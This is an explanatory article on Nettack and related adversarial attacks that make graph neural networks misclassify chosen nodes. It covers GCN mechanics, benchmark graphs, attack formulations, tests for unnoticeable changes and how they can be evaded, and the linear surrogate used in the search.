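# Nettack and other attacks that make a graph neural network misclassify one chosen node

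## Graph neural networks, node classification and attacks on them

Nettack is an algorithm that makes a graph neural network misclassify one chosen node by changing a few of the graph's edges or node features. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as friendships, payments, web links or citations. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann presented Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* at a data-mining conference in August 2018. Earlier research had shown that small deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, but no study had examined whether deep models for graphs had the same weakness. The answer was hard to guess, because drawing on many nodes at once might make a prediction harder to upset, but a change to one node might also spread along the edges and spoil the predictions for others.

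Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) published a second attack that same summer, using reinforcement learning, in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Later researchers usually date the field from these two papers.

Both groups were concerned about fraud. A lender's model may rate a customer as creditworthy partly because the customer has creditworthy contacts, and Dai and colleagues point out that a criminal can easily acquire such contacts on Facebook or LinkedIn. Zügner and colleagues describe a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster does not control. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, also mention spammers who create fake followers so that a platform recommends their fake news more widely.

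### A citation network as two matrices

Most of the experiments use a lower-stakes example, a citation network whose papers are to be sorted by topic. Each paper is a node, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. The usual benchmarks ignore the direction of the citation. Each paper's features are a long row of zeros and ones, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 if the word appears in the paper. A minority of the papers are labeled with their topic, such as neural networks, theory or probabilistic models. Node classification is the task of predicting the topics of the rest.

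Two matrices hold the data set. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, and the entry for papers u and v is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. The feature matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for every word. A node's degree is its number of edges, which is also the sum of its row in A.

An attacker flips entries in these tables from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Because a citation either exists or doesn't, the attacker can't make changes too small to notice, as one can to every pixel of an image, and has to find a few flips that are enough to make the network misclassify the chosen node.

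### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the model that Nettack's designers chiefly had in view, the graph convolutional network or GCN. In its usual two-layer form it is a single formula:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ )

In the first layer, multiplying X by the weight matrix W₁ turns each paper's list of words into a shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by Â, the normalised adjacency matrix, then replaces each paper's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours', and the function ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer repeats this weighted sum, and W₂ converts the result into one score per topic. Softmax turns each paper's scores into probabilities that add up to one, and row v of Z holds the probabilities for paper v.

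Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ so that the model gives high probability to the known topics of the labelled papers. It does this by minimising the sum of −ln Z[v, c] over the labelled papers v, where c is the known topic of v. Few labels are enough; Kipf and Welling used 20 per topic.

Building Â takes two steps. The first adds an edge from every node to itself, so that a paper's own words stay in the sum. The second divides the entry for nodes u and v by √(d̃ᵤ · d̃ᵥ), where d̃ is a node's degree plus one. This scaling lets one set of weights work for nodes of very different degree. It also gives neighbours with few edges more weight than those with many, which matters to an attacker. If a paper has three edges, its d̃ is 4 and its own features enter the sum with weight 1/√(4·4), or 0.25. A neighbour with eight edges enters with weight 1/√(4·9), about 0.17. A neighbour with no other edges enters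 with weight 1/√(4·2), about 0.35, which is more than the paper's own weight.

The formula multiplies by Â twice, so information travels two steps. The first multiplication brings in information from a paper's neighbours, and the second brings in what those neighbours collected from theirs. With the weights held fixed, the words of a paper three steps away have no effect on the prediction. An edge between a node two steps away and a more distant one still has a slight effect, because it changes the nearer node's degree and so its weight. An attacker can therefore alter the prediction for a paper without changing that paper's words or citations. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, see this dependence on other nodes as both a core strength and a major vulnerability of graph convolution.

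### Homophily and the three benchmark graphs

Mixing a paper's features with its neighbours' helps only if the neighbours are informative. In citation networks they are, because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of similar nodes to connect is called homophily, and it can make a classifier much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.798, compared with 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignored the edges.

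Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, measure homophily as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. If edges were drawn at random among k equally large classes, this share would be about 1/k. The citation graph Cora, with seven classes, scores 0.804, far above the 0.14 expected by chance, and CiteSeer, with six, scores 0.736. Such graphs are homophilic. A graph of patents in the same study, with five classes, scores only 0.134, which is below chance. It is heterophilic, meaning that most of its edges join nodes of different classes, as in predator–prey networks. A Facebook graph with two classes scores 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so its edges are almost no help in predicting class.

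Fraud data are often heterophilic. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes how fraudsters camouflage themselves by linking to legitimate accounts, which leaves many connected nodes unlike each other. Fraud is also rare, often well under one per cent of activity, whereas the citation benchmarks have several classes of reasonable size. Results from citation graphs therefore do not transfer directly to fraud detection, the application that most often motivates the research.

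Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on three graphs that much of the later work reuses. Cora-ML and CiteSeer are citation networks. PolBlogs records links between American political blogs around the 2004 election, with each blog classed as liberal or conservative. Its nodes have no features, so an attacker can change only the edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Features | Classes |
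|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 2,879 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | none | 2 |

The counts cover only the largest connected component of each graph, the biggest set of nodes in which a path links every pair. The average degrees follow from these counts. Five new edges would more than double the connections of a typical CiteSeer paper, but would be a small addition to a typical political blog relative to its existing connections. The 2018 experiments used labels for 20 per cent of the nodes, half of them for training and half for deciding when to stop training.

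Different papers sometimes use the same name for different data. The Nettack paper labels its Cora-ML results "Cora", but Cora-ML is a different data set from the Cora of Kipf and Welling, which has 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 1,433 word features. Copies of CiteSeer also differ. The one that Zhu and colleagues used has the same 2,110 nodes but 3,668 edges. This alone may explain small differences in success rates between papers.

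### Changing the graph before or after training

Node classification on these benchmarks is transductive, meaning that a single graph holds both the labelled and unlabelled papers during training. The model can use the unlabelled papers' words and citations, but not their topics. In inductive learning, the nodes to classify arrive after training, as new examples do in an ordinary machine-learning test.

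In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, so the model keeps the weights it learned from the original graph. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, and the analyst then trains the model on the changed graph. In both cases, the model makes its prediction from the changed graph.

Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because each candidate change to the graph also changes the weights that training would produce. An exact solution would have to retrain the model for each candidate. Poisoning is still the natural threat in the transductive setting, because the nodes under test are part of the training data and changing their edges before training changes that data. Evasion requires the analyst to train on a clean graph and keep using the old weights after the graph changes, which Zügner and colleagues judged unrealistic. They tested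 both attacks but reported most of their results for poisoning.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a defender can achieve perfect robustness in a transductive evasion test by memorising the clean graph. The defender keeps a copy of the graph from training, discards any changed graph that arrives later, and predicts from the copy. No evasion attack can then succeed, and accuracy on the clean graph does not suffer. This defence is useless in practice because it also discards every legitimate change to the graph.

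A model can also learn much the same trick in training without being designed to. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible graph network on Cora against a strong simulated attacker. For the unlabelled nodes, they used topics that an earlier model had predicted from the clean graph. The network's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack because it had memorised which features went with which predicted topic. *EvA* (2025), which introduces an evolutionary attack, likewise warns that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness. High scores against evasion on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for a defence, unless the test nodes were absent from training.

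That objection applies to the benchmark, and evasion is still a real danger. A bank is open to this kind of attack if it trains a fraud model once and then applies it to a network that gains accounts every day. Gosch and colleagues think robustness at test time matters most in such cases, where the data change naturally and some changes may be malicious.

### One target or many, and what the attacker knows

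Nettack is a single-target attack, meaning that it tries to change the prediction for one node, the target node. A global attack aims to spoil as many predictions as possible, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust? (2023)* stresses that it must do so with a single changed adjacency matrix. A single-target attack run on a hundred nodes in turn can produce a different graph for each target. According to Zügner and Günnemann, all attacks on node classification before their own in 2019 were single-target.

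Many papers call the two kinds of attack "targeted" and "untargeted". These names can be confusing because elsewhere in machine learning a targeted attack forces a particular wrong answer. Dai and colleagues call their attack non-targeted because any wrong class counts as a success, but Jin and colleagues list it as targeted because it goes after chosen nodes.

For a global attack, the natural measure of success is the drop in accuracy over all test nodes. For one node, accuracy is only right or wrong, and researchers often use the classification margin instead:

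margin of v = Z[v, c] − the largest Z[v, c′] over all classes c′ other than c

Here c is the true class of v. If the model gives a theory paper a probability of 0.7 for theory, 0.2 for neural networks and 0.1 for probabilistic models, the margin is 0.5. If an added citation shifts these to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05, the margin falls to −0.25, and a negative margin means the model misclassifies the paper. The model also makes mistakes on clean graphs, so a margin can be negative without an attack. A fair test has to separate these mistakes from the ones the attack causes.

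How far an attacker can push the margin down depends partly on what the attacker knows about the victim model, the model whose predictions are at stake. Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the victim's weights.
- A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training labels, and can use them to train a surrogate, a stand-in model to attack in the victim's place.
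- A black-box attacker has neither weights nor training labels, but can put queries to the victim and observe the labels or scores it returns.

The order from white-box to black-box only partly ranks attackers from strongest to weakest. A gray-box attacker never needs to query the victim model, while a black-box attacker may need to query it many times, which a bank could notice. Dai and colleagues split the black-box level further by whether the model returns its confidence or only a class, and by whether the attacker can query it about every node or only some.

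Nettack is a gray-box attack. The attacker trains a surrogate model, chooses the changes that work best against it, and relies on them to fool the victim model too. As for the graph, Zügner and colleagues assume by default that the attacker can see every node, edge and feature, but can change only some of them and cannot see the test nodes' labels. They chose this as a worst case for judging how vulnerable a model is, though few real fraudsters would have such a complete view of a bank's customers.

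## The attack problem for one target, and the tests for hidden changes

Nettack takes a clean graph, with adjacency matrix A and feature matrix X, and returns a changed graph with matrices A′ and X′. Zügner and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches the allowed graphs for the one that pushes the target node furthest towards a wrong class. The set of allowed graphs depends on the nodes the attacker controls, a budget for changes, and two tests that rule out changes an analyst might spot.

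### Attacker nodes and the budget

The attacker can change the features of attacker nodes only, and can add or remove an edge only if at least one end is an attacker node. The attacker can therefore link an attacker node to any other node without anyone's consent. This rule fits citations better than friendships on a social network, which both people must accept.

In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker works only through nodes other than the target, such as hijacked accounts close to the target account. Taken literally, the rule about edges would still let an influencer attack add an edge between an attacker node and the target, which would change the target's own connections. GreatX, a Python library of attacks on graph models, excludes such edges in its version of Nettack.

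Researchers also choose the attacker nodes differently, so success rates for influencer attacks are hard to compare between papers. Zügner and colleagues picked five at random from the target's neighbourhood. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a faster single-target attack, uses all of the target's neighbours. GreatX picks the five neighbours whose removal would most weaken the correct prediction, and adds nodes from elsewhere if the target has fewer than five neighbours.

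The budget Δ limits the total number of changes:

Σ |X[u, i] − X′[u, i]| + Σ |A[u, v] − A′[u, v]| ≤ Δ

The first sum runs over every node u and feature i. The second runs over every pair of nodes once, so an edge counts as one change even though it fills two entries in the matrix. Adding a word to a paper counts the same as adding a citation.

For their main experiments, Zügner and colleagues set Δ to the target's degree plus two, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. A paper with four citations gets a budget of six changes. The attacker could delete all four citations and add two false ones, or keep the four and add six. Li and colleagues allow only as many changes as the target has edges, which is also the default in GreatX. GreatX also blocks any deletion that would leave a node with no edges.

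### The objective and the training problem inside it

The attacker wants some wrong class to become as probable as possible relative to the old one. Written out, the problem is:

maximise over A′, X′: the largest value of ln Z\*[v₀, c] − ln Z\*[v₀, c_old] over all classes c ≠ c_old

subject to: Z\* = f(A′, X′; θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ; A′, X′)

The target is v₀, and c_old is its class in the clean graph, which is the true label or the model's prediction. θ stands for the model's weights, f for the network, and L for the training loss, the sum of −ln Z over the labelled nodes. The objective takes the largest value over all the wrong classes, so the attacker can aim for any of them.

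In the earlier example of a theory paper, the log-probability gap is ln 0.2 − ln 0.7, or about −1.25, before the attack. After the added citation, it is ln 0.6 − ln 0.35, or about 0.54. A positive gap means the model misclassifies the paper. The gap has the opposite sign to the classification margin. It grows without limit as the probability of the old class approaches zero, whereas the margin cannot fall below −1.

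The last line of the problem makes it bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another. The attacker chooses a graph, and the analyst then trains a model on it by minimising L. To evaluate a graph, the attacker has to know which weights the training would produce. In the evasion version, θ\* minimises L on the clean graph instead, so the attack doesn't change the weights.

The attacker cannot try every option. In a direct attack on a CiteSeer paper, the attacker could add or remove an edge between the target and any of 2,109 other nodes. There are about 350 trillion possible sets of five such changes, and in a poisoning attack each set would need its own training run. Earlier poisoning attacks on other kinds of data avoided this by replacing the inner training problem with the conditions that hold at its minimum. Zügner and colleagues could not do the same, because graph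 data are discrete and the network has too many weights. Nettack instead trains a simplified surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps its weights fixed during the search.

### What the attacker knows

The default assumption is that the attacker sees the whole graph. This is the worst case for knowledge of the data, because less information can only narrow an attacker's options. But a white-box attacker, who also has the victim model's weights, may do better.

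Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack on Cora-ML with an attacker who saw only the part of the graph nearest the target. This part started with the target's neighbours and grew outwards until it held a set share of the nodes. They trained the surrogate on this part alone, copied the attacker's changes into the full graph and then trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still did substantial damage when the attacker saw only 10 per cent of the graph. An influencer attack needed about 75 per cent of the graph, and more changes. Fraudsters who act through their own account would therefore need to know little about the rest of a bank's network, if they can train a surrogate on what they see.

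### The degree test

A small budget doesn't guarantee that changes go unnoticed. People can compare an original image with an altered one by eye, but they can't check a graph of thousands of nodes that way. Zügner and colleagues therefore require the changed graph to keep certain statistical properties of the original. For edges, they chose the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on.

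In many real networks, the degree distribution roughly follows a power law, with the share of nodes of degree d proportional to d^(−α). Most nodes therefore have few edges, and a few have very many. A larger α makes high degrees rarer. The test checks whether a single power law fits the degrees before and after the attack about as well as a separate power law for each.

It begins by estimating α from all n nodes whose degree is at least some minimum, d_min:

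α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) )

It does this for the clean graph, for the changed graph, and for the two lists of degrees put together. For each of the three, it then computes a log-likelihood, which is higher the better the power law fits:

ℓ = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln dᵢ

The test statistic compares the separate fits with the combined one:

Λ = 2ℓ(clean) + 2ℓ(changed) − 2ℓ(combined)

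If the two lists of degrees are identical, Λ is zero. Nettack considers an edge change only if Λ, always measured against the original graph, stays below about 0.004.

Zügner and colleagues got this threshold by setting the critical p-value at 0.95 instead of the usual 0.05. With a p-value of 0.05, statisticians conclude that two samples come from different distributions if a gap as large as the one they see would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, which for this test means a Λ above 3.84. Using 0.95 lowers the threshold about a thousandfold, so the test would raise a false alarm for 95 per cent of pairs of samples that come from the same power law.

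Zügner and colleagues had in mind an analyst who suspects tampering and would rather investigate many unaltered graphs than miss a manipulated one. They could not easily calculate how often the test would miss manipulation, but misses generally become rarer as false alarms become more common. They therefore accepted a very high false alarm rate and concluded that changes which pass even this test are unnoticeable.

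In the 2018 conference version, the last term of the log-likelihood has a plus sign where it should have a minus. With a plus, high degrees would raise the likelihood, although they are rare in a power law. Zügner and colleagues list the mistake on their project page and say they corrected the paper's online version and the code in December 2021. Their note gives the bracket as (α − 1), while the paper has (α + 1), but this does not affect the test because the constant cancels out of Λ. The wrong sign, however, makes Λ larger for the same small change to the degrees if d_min is two or more, so the faulty test was stricter than intended. The error is therefore unlikely to have made the early attacks look more successful than they were.

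When Zügner and colleagues ran the attack without the test, the degree distribution drifted further from the original as they made more changes. The attack on the surrogate still succeeded when they applied the test, and they concluded that their constraints do not hinder the attack. This suggests that the test rules out few of the changes an attacker would want to make.

### The feature test

For features, Zügner and colleagues look at which words occur together. Removing a word is always allowed, since it creates no new combination. They rejected comparing how often each word occurs before and after the attack. If an attacker puts two words that have never appeared together into the same paper, the overall word counts hardly change, but a reader might notice at once.

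To decide whether the attacker may add a word, they build a second graph in which each node is a word and an edge joins two words that appear in the same paper. Imagine picking one of the paper's existing words at random and then following a random edge to another word. The probability of arriving at the new word i is:

p(i | S) = (1 / |S|) · Σ E[i, j] / dⱼ

S is the set of words already in the paper, and the sum runs over each word j in S. E[i, j] is 1 if words i and j have appeared together and 0 if not, and dⱼ is the number of different words that j has appeared with. The attacker may add word i if this probability is more than half of the highest possible value, which a word reaches if it has appeared with every word in the paper.

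Suppose a paper contains the words "bayesian", "inference" and "results", which have appeared with 10, 20 and 1,000 other words respectively. Their contributions are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, which total 0.151, so a new word must score more than half of that, 0.0755. (We can skip dividing by the number of words because it affects both sides equally.) A word that has appeared only with "bayesian" scores 0.1 and passes. A word that has appeared with both "inference" and "results" scores 0.051 and fails. Common words like "results" add almost nothing to the score because they appear with so many other words.

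The test changed which words Nettack altered most often in Cora-ML. Without it, the ten most frequent for papers on neural networks included "david", which occurred in no paper of that class, and those for papers on probabilistic models included "chemical", which was also absent from its class. With the test, neither word was on the lists. The main words for neural-network papers were then "probabilistic", "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which already occurred between 25 and 38 times in the class.

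These replacements are harder to spot, but they are also words from a neighbouring topic, probabilistic models. If an attacker gives a paper enough of that topic's words and citations, it becomes less clear that the model is wrong to assign the paper to that topic.

Many later experiments probably never use the feature test. GreatX applies the degree test by default, with the same threshold of 0.004, but changes features only if the user asks it to. It can do so only when the features are zeros and ones.

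### Whether the degree test hides an attack on one node

A direct attack makes all its changes at one node, so it may barely affect the degree distribution of the whole graph. Suppose a graph has 2,000 nodes with a degree of at least two, d_min is set to two, and the average ln d is 1.5. An attacker uses the full budget of six to join a node with four edges to six nodes that have three edges each, which raises the target's degree from four to ten. Λ is only about 0.002, half the threshold, so all six edges pass the test. In a graph twice as large, the same six edges would give a Λ of about 0.001.

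The test is much less strict than its critical p-value of 0.95 suggests, because that figure applies to two independent samples, and the changed graph is an edited copy of the clean one. Nearly all the degrees are the same in both, so Λ starts at zero and a few changes barely move it. An analyst who looked at the target's own history would notice at once that its connections had more than doubled. *EvA* describes a local rule from 2023 that comes closer to such a check. It prevents any node's degree from growing by more than a set fraction, such as half, so a node with four edges could gain only two.

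An attacker can also change edges without changing the degree distribution, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. The attacker replaces an edge between nodes i and j and another between u and v with edges from i to v and from u to j. All four nodes keep their degrees, so Λ is zero. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, the swap turns two same-class edges into two different-class edges. Enough of these swaps make a homophilic graph heterophilic without affecting the test. Gosch and colleagues also point out that the test assumes a power law, which not every real network follows.

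Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measured how easily an attacker can evade such tests. They examined Nettack's degree test and three others, which compare degrees, clustering (how many of a node's neighbours are joined to each other) and the similarity of neighbours' features. They used a global attack on Cora to propose four times as many false edges as they needed and, for each test, picked the ones that raised its score least. This cut the scores by 64 to 100 per cent. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect, and it became slightly more effective when the edges were chosen to evade Nettack's degree test.

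Jo and colleagues also found that an attacker who selects edges this way can keep the scores near zero until the false edges reach 5 to 12 per cent of the original number. Below 10 per cent, none of the four tests reached significance at the usual 0.05 level. Cora has 5,278 edges, so 10 per cent is more than 500, whereas a typical Nettack attack changes about six. Nettack's own threshold is far lower than the one used here, but the difference in the number of edges is still very large.

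Their alternative, HideNSeek, replaces fixed statistics with a model trained to tell the graph's existing edges from randomly chosen pairs of unconnected nodes, without being told which edges are false. Jo and colleagues then measure how well its scores separate genuine edges from added ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against Metattack, the global attack that Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2019, HideNSeek scored 0.894 on Cora, while a model that used only node degrees scored 0.549. The degree-only model did better against an attack that picks nodes at the periphery of the network, scoring 0.880 compared with 0.941 for HideNSeek. Jo and colleagues did not test Nettack, but HideNSeek judges edges individually, which makes it promising for single-target attacks.

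### Other ways to measure a suspicious change

Li and colleagues proposed a different simple statistic, degree assortativity change. Degree assortativity, r, is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It runs from −1, when highly connected nodes link mainly to sparsely connected ones, to 1, when nodes link to others of similar degree. Li and colleagues attack a group of targets one at a time, average the absolute change in r, and divide by the original r. A smaller result means a less noticeable attack. They prefer r to the power-law exponent because it is easier to compute and reflects more of the graph's structure.

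However, it has much the same weakness. Gosch and colleagues show that the edge swap still works if the attacker chooses edges whose ends have matching degrees, because r then stays exactly the same. They also note that the attacks in Li and colleagues' experiments were very effective but changed r by less than 1 per cent on most data sets. Neither r nor the degree distribution depends on what the nodes contain.

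*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) uses homophily, the similarity between connected nodes, to test for hidden changes in attacks that add new nodes to a graph. The test compares each node's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and requires the distribution of these similarities to stay close to the original. Nettack checks degrees edge by edge, but an attacker cannot easily check homophily that way, so the method builds the requirement into the attack's objective.

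The evidence is mixed on whether this would detect an attack like Nettack. According to Gosch and colleagues, adding nodes clearly changes the distribution, but changing existing nodes' edges barely affects it. *Disttack* (2024), which introduces an attack on models trained across several machines, reports that both Metattack and the attack by Li and colleagues shift the distribution markedly. The size of the attacks may explain the difference.

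*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes a more recent attack on graphs whose nodes carry text. It gives a mathematical bound showing that the graph's overall homophily can change only a little if the attacker alters a small share of the edges and changes the text only slightly. But any average over thousands of nodes will hardly move if an attacker changes only a few of them, so the bound offers little assurance about how the target itself would look to someone who inspected it.

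### Whether the changes alter the true class

Neither of Nettack's tests for hidden changes checks whether the node still belongs to its old class. An altered photo of a cat counts as an adversarial example because it still shows a cat. If an attacker replaces most of a node's connections, it is less obvious that the node's class stays the same, even if the change is perfectly hidden.

Gosch and colleagues studied the problem on artificial graphs, where they could calculate the answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. The probability that two nodes are joined is 0.63 per cent if they are in the same class and 0.15 per cent if they are not. An average node therefore has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, nearly the same as in Cora. Each node also has 21 numerical features, scattered around an average for its class. A setting called K controls how far apart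 the two averages are, in standard deviations, so a higher K makes it easier to tell a node's class from its features.

Gosch and colleagues know how the graph was generated, so they can compute the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable class given the features, the edges and the other nodes' labels. No classifier can be more accurate on average. They take its prediction as the node's true class, and count the class as changed when that prediction changes.

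The edge probabilities show why a few changes can be enough. Adding an edge to a node of the other class shifts the log-odds of the target's true class by about ln(0.15/0.63), or −1.4, and removing an edge to a node of the same class has the same effect. Each false edge therefore cancels out one genuine edge. If all d of the target's neighbours share its class and we ignore features, d false edges produce a tie and d + 1 change the predicted class. Nettack's budget of d + 2 is one more than needed.

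Informative features can prevent this. On average they add K²/2 to the log-odds in favour of the true class. That is 0.5 at K = 1, about a third of what one edge contributes, and 12.5 at K = 5, nearly as much as nine edges.

For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They connected every new node to a given number of nodes from the other class and checked whether the Bayes classifier changed its prediction. The table shows how often it did, in per cent. The first row gives the accuracy possible from features alone.

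| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| True class changed, 1 false edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 false edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 false edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

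With Nettack's budget and K = 1, the true class changed for 99.4 per cent of nodes. Three false edges were enough to change it for nearly half. Under this budget, most nodes keep their original class only when the features alone almost determine it. Citation networks probably don't meet that condition, since the GCN in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks* was far more accurate than a network that ignored the edges.

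If an attack changes a node's true class, a model that keeps its original prediction is now wrong, but an ordinary robustness test counts this as a success and so can overrate a defence. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With a budget equal to the node's degree and K = 0.5, they found that over-robustness made up 30.3 per cent of a GCN's apparent robustness to a weak attack, which adds edges to the other-class nodes with the most similar features. The figure was 11.4 per cent under Nettack, which picks more damaging edges. Letting the known labels of neighbouring nodes influence the predictions reduced the figure for the weak attack to 20.9 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

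They also checked whether Nettack's degree test helps stop changes from altering the true class. The first set of graphs does not follow a power law, so they ran Nettack with and without the test on a second type that does. Over-robustness was almost the same in both cases, so the test does little to prevent such changes.

Nettack's successes are still real, because the same budgets also allow many changes that fool the model without changing the node's true class. In the 2018 experiments, Nettack needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate misclassify a node, often well below the full budget. Gosch and colleagues also found that, when the attack is strong, accounting for the true class does not change which models rank as more robust. Nettack can therefore be a fair way to compare models even if the success rate at full budget overstates their faults.

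It is uncertain how far the result applies to real data. Jo and colleagues object that it depends on artificial graphs with a known best classifier, and that extending it to real graphs is difficult. Gosch and colleagues had only indirect evidence from real graphs. On Cora-ML, they connected test nodes to similar nodes of another class until a GCN changed its prediction. For nodes with one genuine edge, the median number of added edges required was more than ten. They suspect over-robustness, but nobody can compute the true classes of those nodes after the change.

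"True class" can also mean different things. In the artificial graphs, it is the most probable class given the visible evidence. A real paper's topic depends on its text, so a false citation in a database doesn't change it. Likewise, a fraudster who acquires respectable contacts is still a fraudster, and a bank would want its model to classify the fraudster correctly despite those contacts. But if a criminal takes over an honest customer's account and starts using it, the account's behaviour has really changed, and a model that still classifies it as honest is wrong. The graph may look the same in both fraud cases. With a budget of degree plus two, the attacker can replace so much of the evidence that no classifier could be expected to recover the original class from the graph alone.

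Counting changes is a crude way to measure how much evidence an attacker has replaced, because some edges matter more than others. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, give each added edge a score that they call link noise:

LN(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √( (|Nᵤ| + 1)(|Nᵥ| + 1) )

|Nᵤ| is the number of node u's neighbours, counting u itself, and DIS measures how much the model's predicted class probabilities for the two nodes differ. For a target with three edges, a new neighbour that had one edge gets a weight of 1/√(5 · 3), or 0.26. One that had eight edges gets 1/√(5 · 10), or 0.14. If the two are equally unlike the target, the first does almost twice the damage, but Nettack's budget counts each as one change.

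Fang and colleagues use link noise, a measure of how harmful an edge is, to design attacks, not to judge whether an analyst would notice them. They consider only edges added to homophilic graphs. In these graphs, the most harmful edges join nodes that have little in common, so an analyst can look for such edges.

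## The linear surrogate, the scoring of edits and the greedy search

Training the surrogate only once avoids retraining it for every changed graph, but the attacker must still find the best set of changes for the surrogate's fixed weights. Zügner and colleagues consider even this problem intractable, because the changes are discrete and must pass the tests for hidden changes. They therefore simplify the surrogate so that they can quickly calculate the exact effect of a single change, and then choose changes one at a time.

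### A graph convolutional network without ReLU

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN with the function ReLU taken out. The formula then becomes a plain product of matrices, Â · Â · X · W₁ · W₂. The two weight matrices now stand side by side, so a single matrix W can replace them:

Z′ = softmax( Â² X W )

W has a row for every feature and a column for every class, so for CiteSeer it has 3,703 rows and 6 columns. Its entry for word i and class c measures how strongly the word counts as evidence for the class. Â² is the normalised adjacency matrix multiplied by itself. Its entry for nodes u and v is the weight of v's features in the prediction for u after two rounds of mixing.

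In practice, attackers train an ordinary GCN with some parts switched off. DeepRobust is another Python library of attacks, and the code in its guide, *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*, disables ReLU and the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). The code gives each node 16 hidden values between the two layers and trains the model once on the clean graph. After training, GreatX multiplies the layers' weight matrices together to get W, which it keeps fixed. If the surrogate has bias terms, GreatX ignores them and warns that the model may be a poor choice for Nettack.

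Li and colleagues liken the surrogate to SGC, a linear GCN that other researchers proposed as a classifier in its own right. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, extend the same simplification to a network with any number of layers L, giving the scores Â^L X W.

Removing ReLU saves computation because it separates the features from the edges. In a GCN with ReLU, a new edge changes the hidden values of several nodes and may change which of them ReLU sets to zero, so the attacker has to recompute the hidden layer. In the linear model, the product XW doesn't depend on the edges, so the attacker computes it once and then only has to work out how an edge changes the weights in Â².

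### The surrogate loss

The attacker's objective is a gap between two log-probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the logarithm of a probability is the score minus a term that is the same for every class of that node. This term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the attacker can skip softmax and compare the scores themselves:

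Lₛ(A, X) = the largest value of [Â²XW][v₀, c] − [Â²XW][v₀, c_old] over all classes c ≠ c_old

Zügner and colleagues call Lₛ the surrogate loss. It equals the surrogate's log-probability gap exactly, so a positive value means that the surrogate misclassifies the target v₀.

Write C for the product XW, which has a row for every node and a column for every class. The target's score for class c is then a weighted sum over nodes:

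Σ [Â²][v₀, u] · C[u, c], summed over every node u

The weights come from the target's row of Â². For CiteSeer, this row has 2,110 of the matrix's roughly 4.5 million entries. Most of them are zero, because an entry is positive only if the two nodes are at most two steps apart. Suppose a CiteSeer paper has three neighbours with four edges each. Within two steps it can reach itself, its three neighbours and at most nine other papers, so at least 2,097 entries in its row are zero.

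A graph of five nodes is small enough to follow by hand. Its edges are t–a, a–d and b–c, and the target is t. There are two classes, so each node needs only one number, its score for the wrong class minus its score for the old class. Let this be −1 for t, a and d, and +1 for b and c. With a node's own edge to itself included, a has a d̃ of 3 and every other node has 2. The target's row of Â² is

t: 0.417, a: 0.340, d: 0.167, b: 0, c: 0

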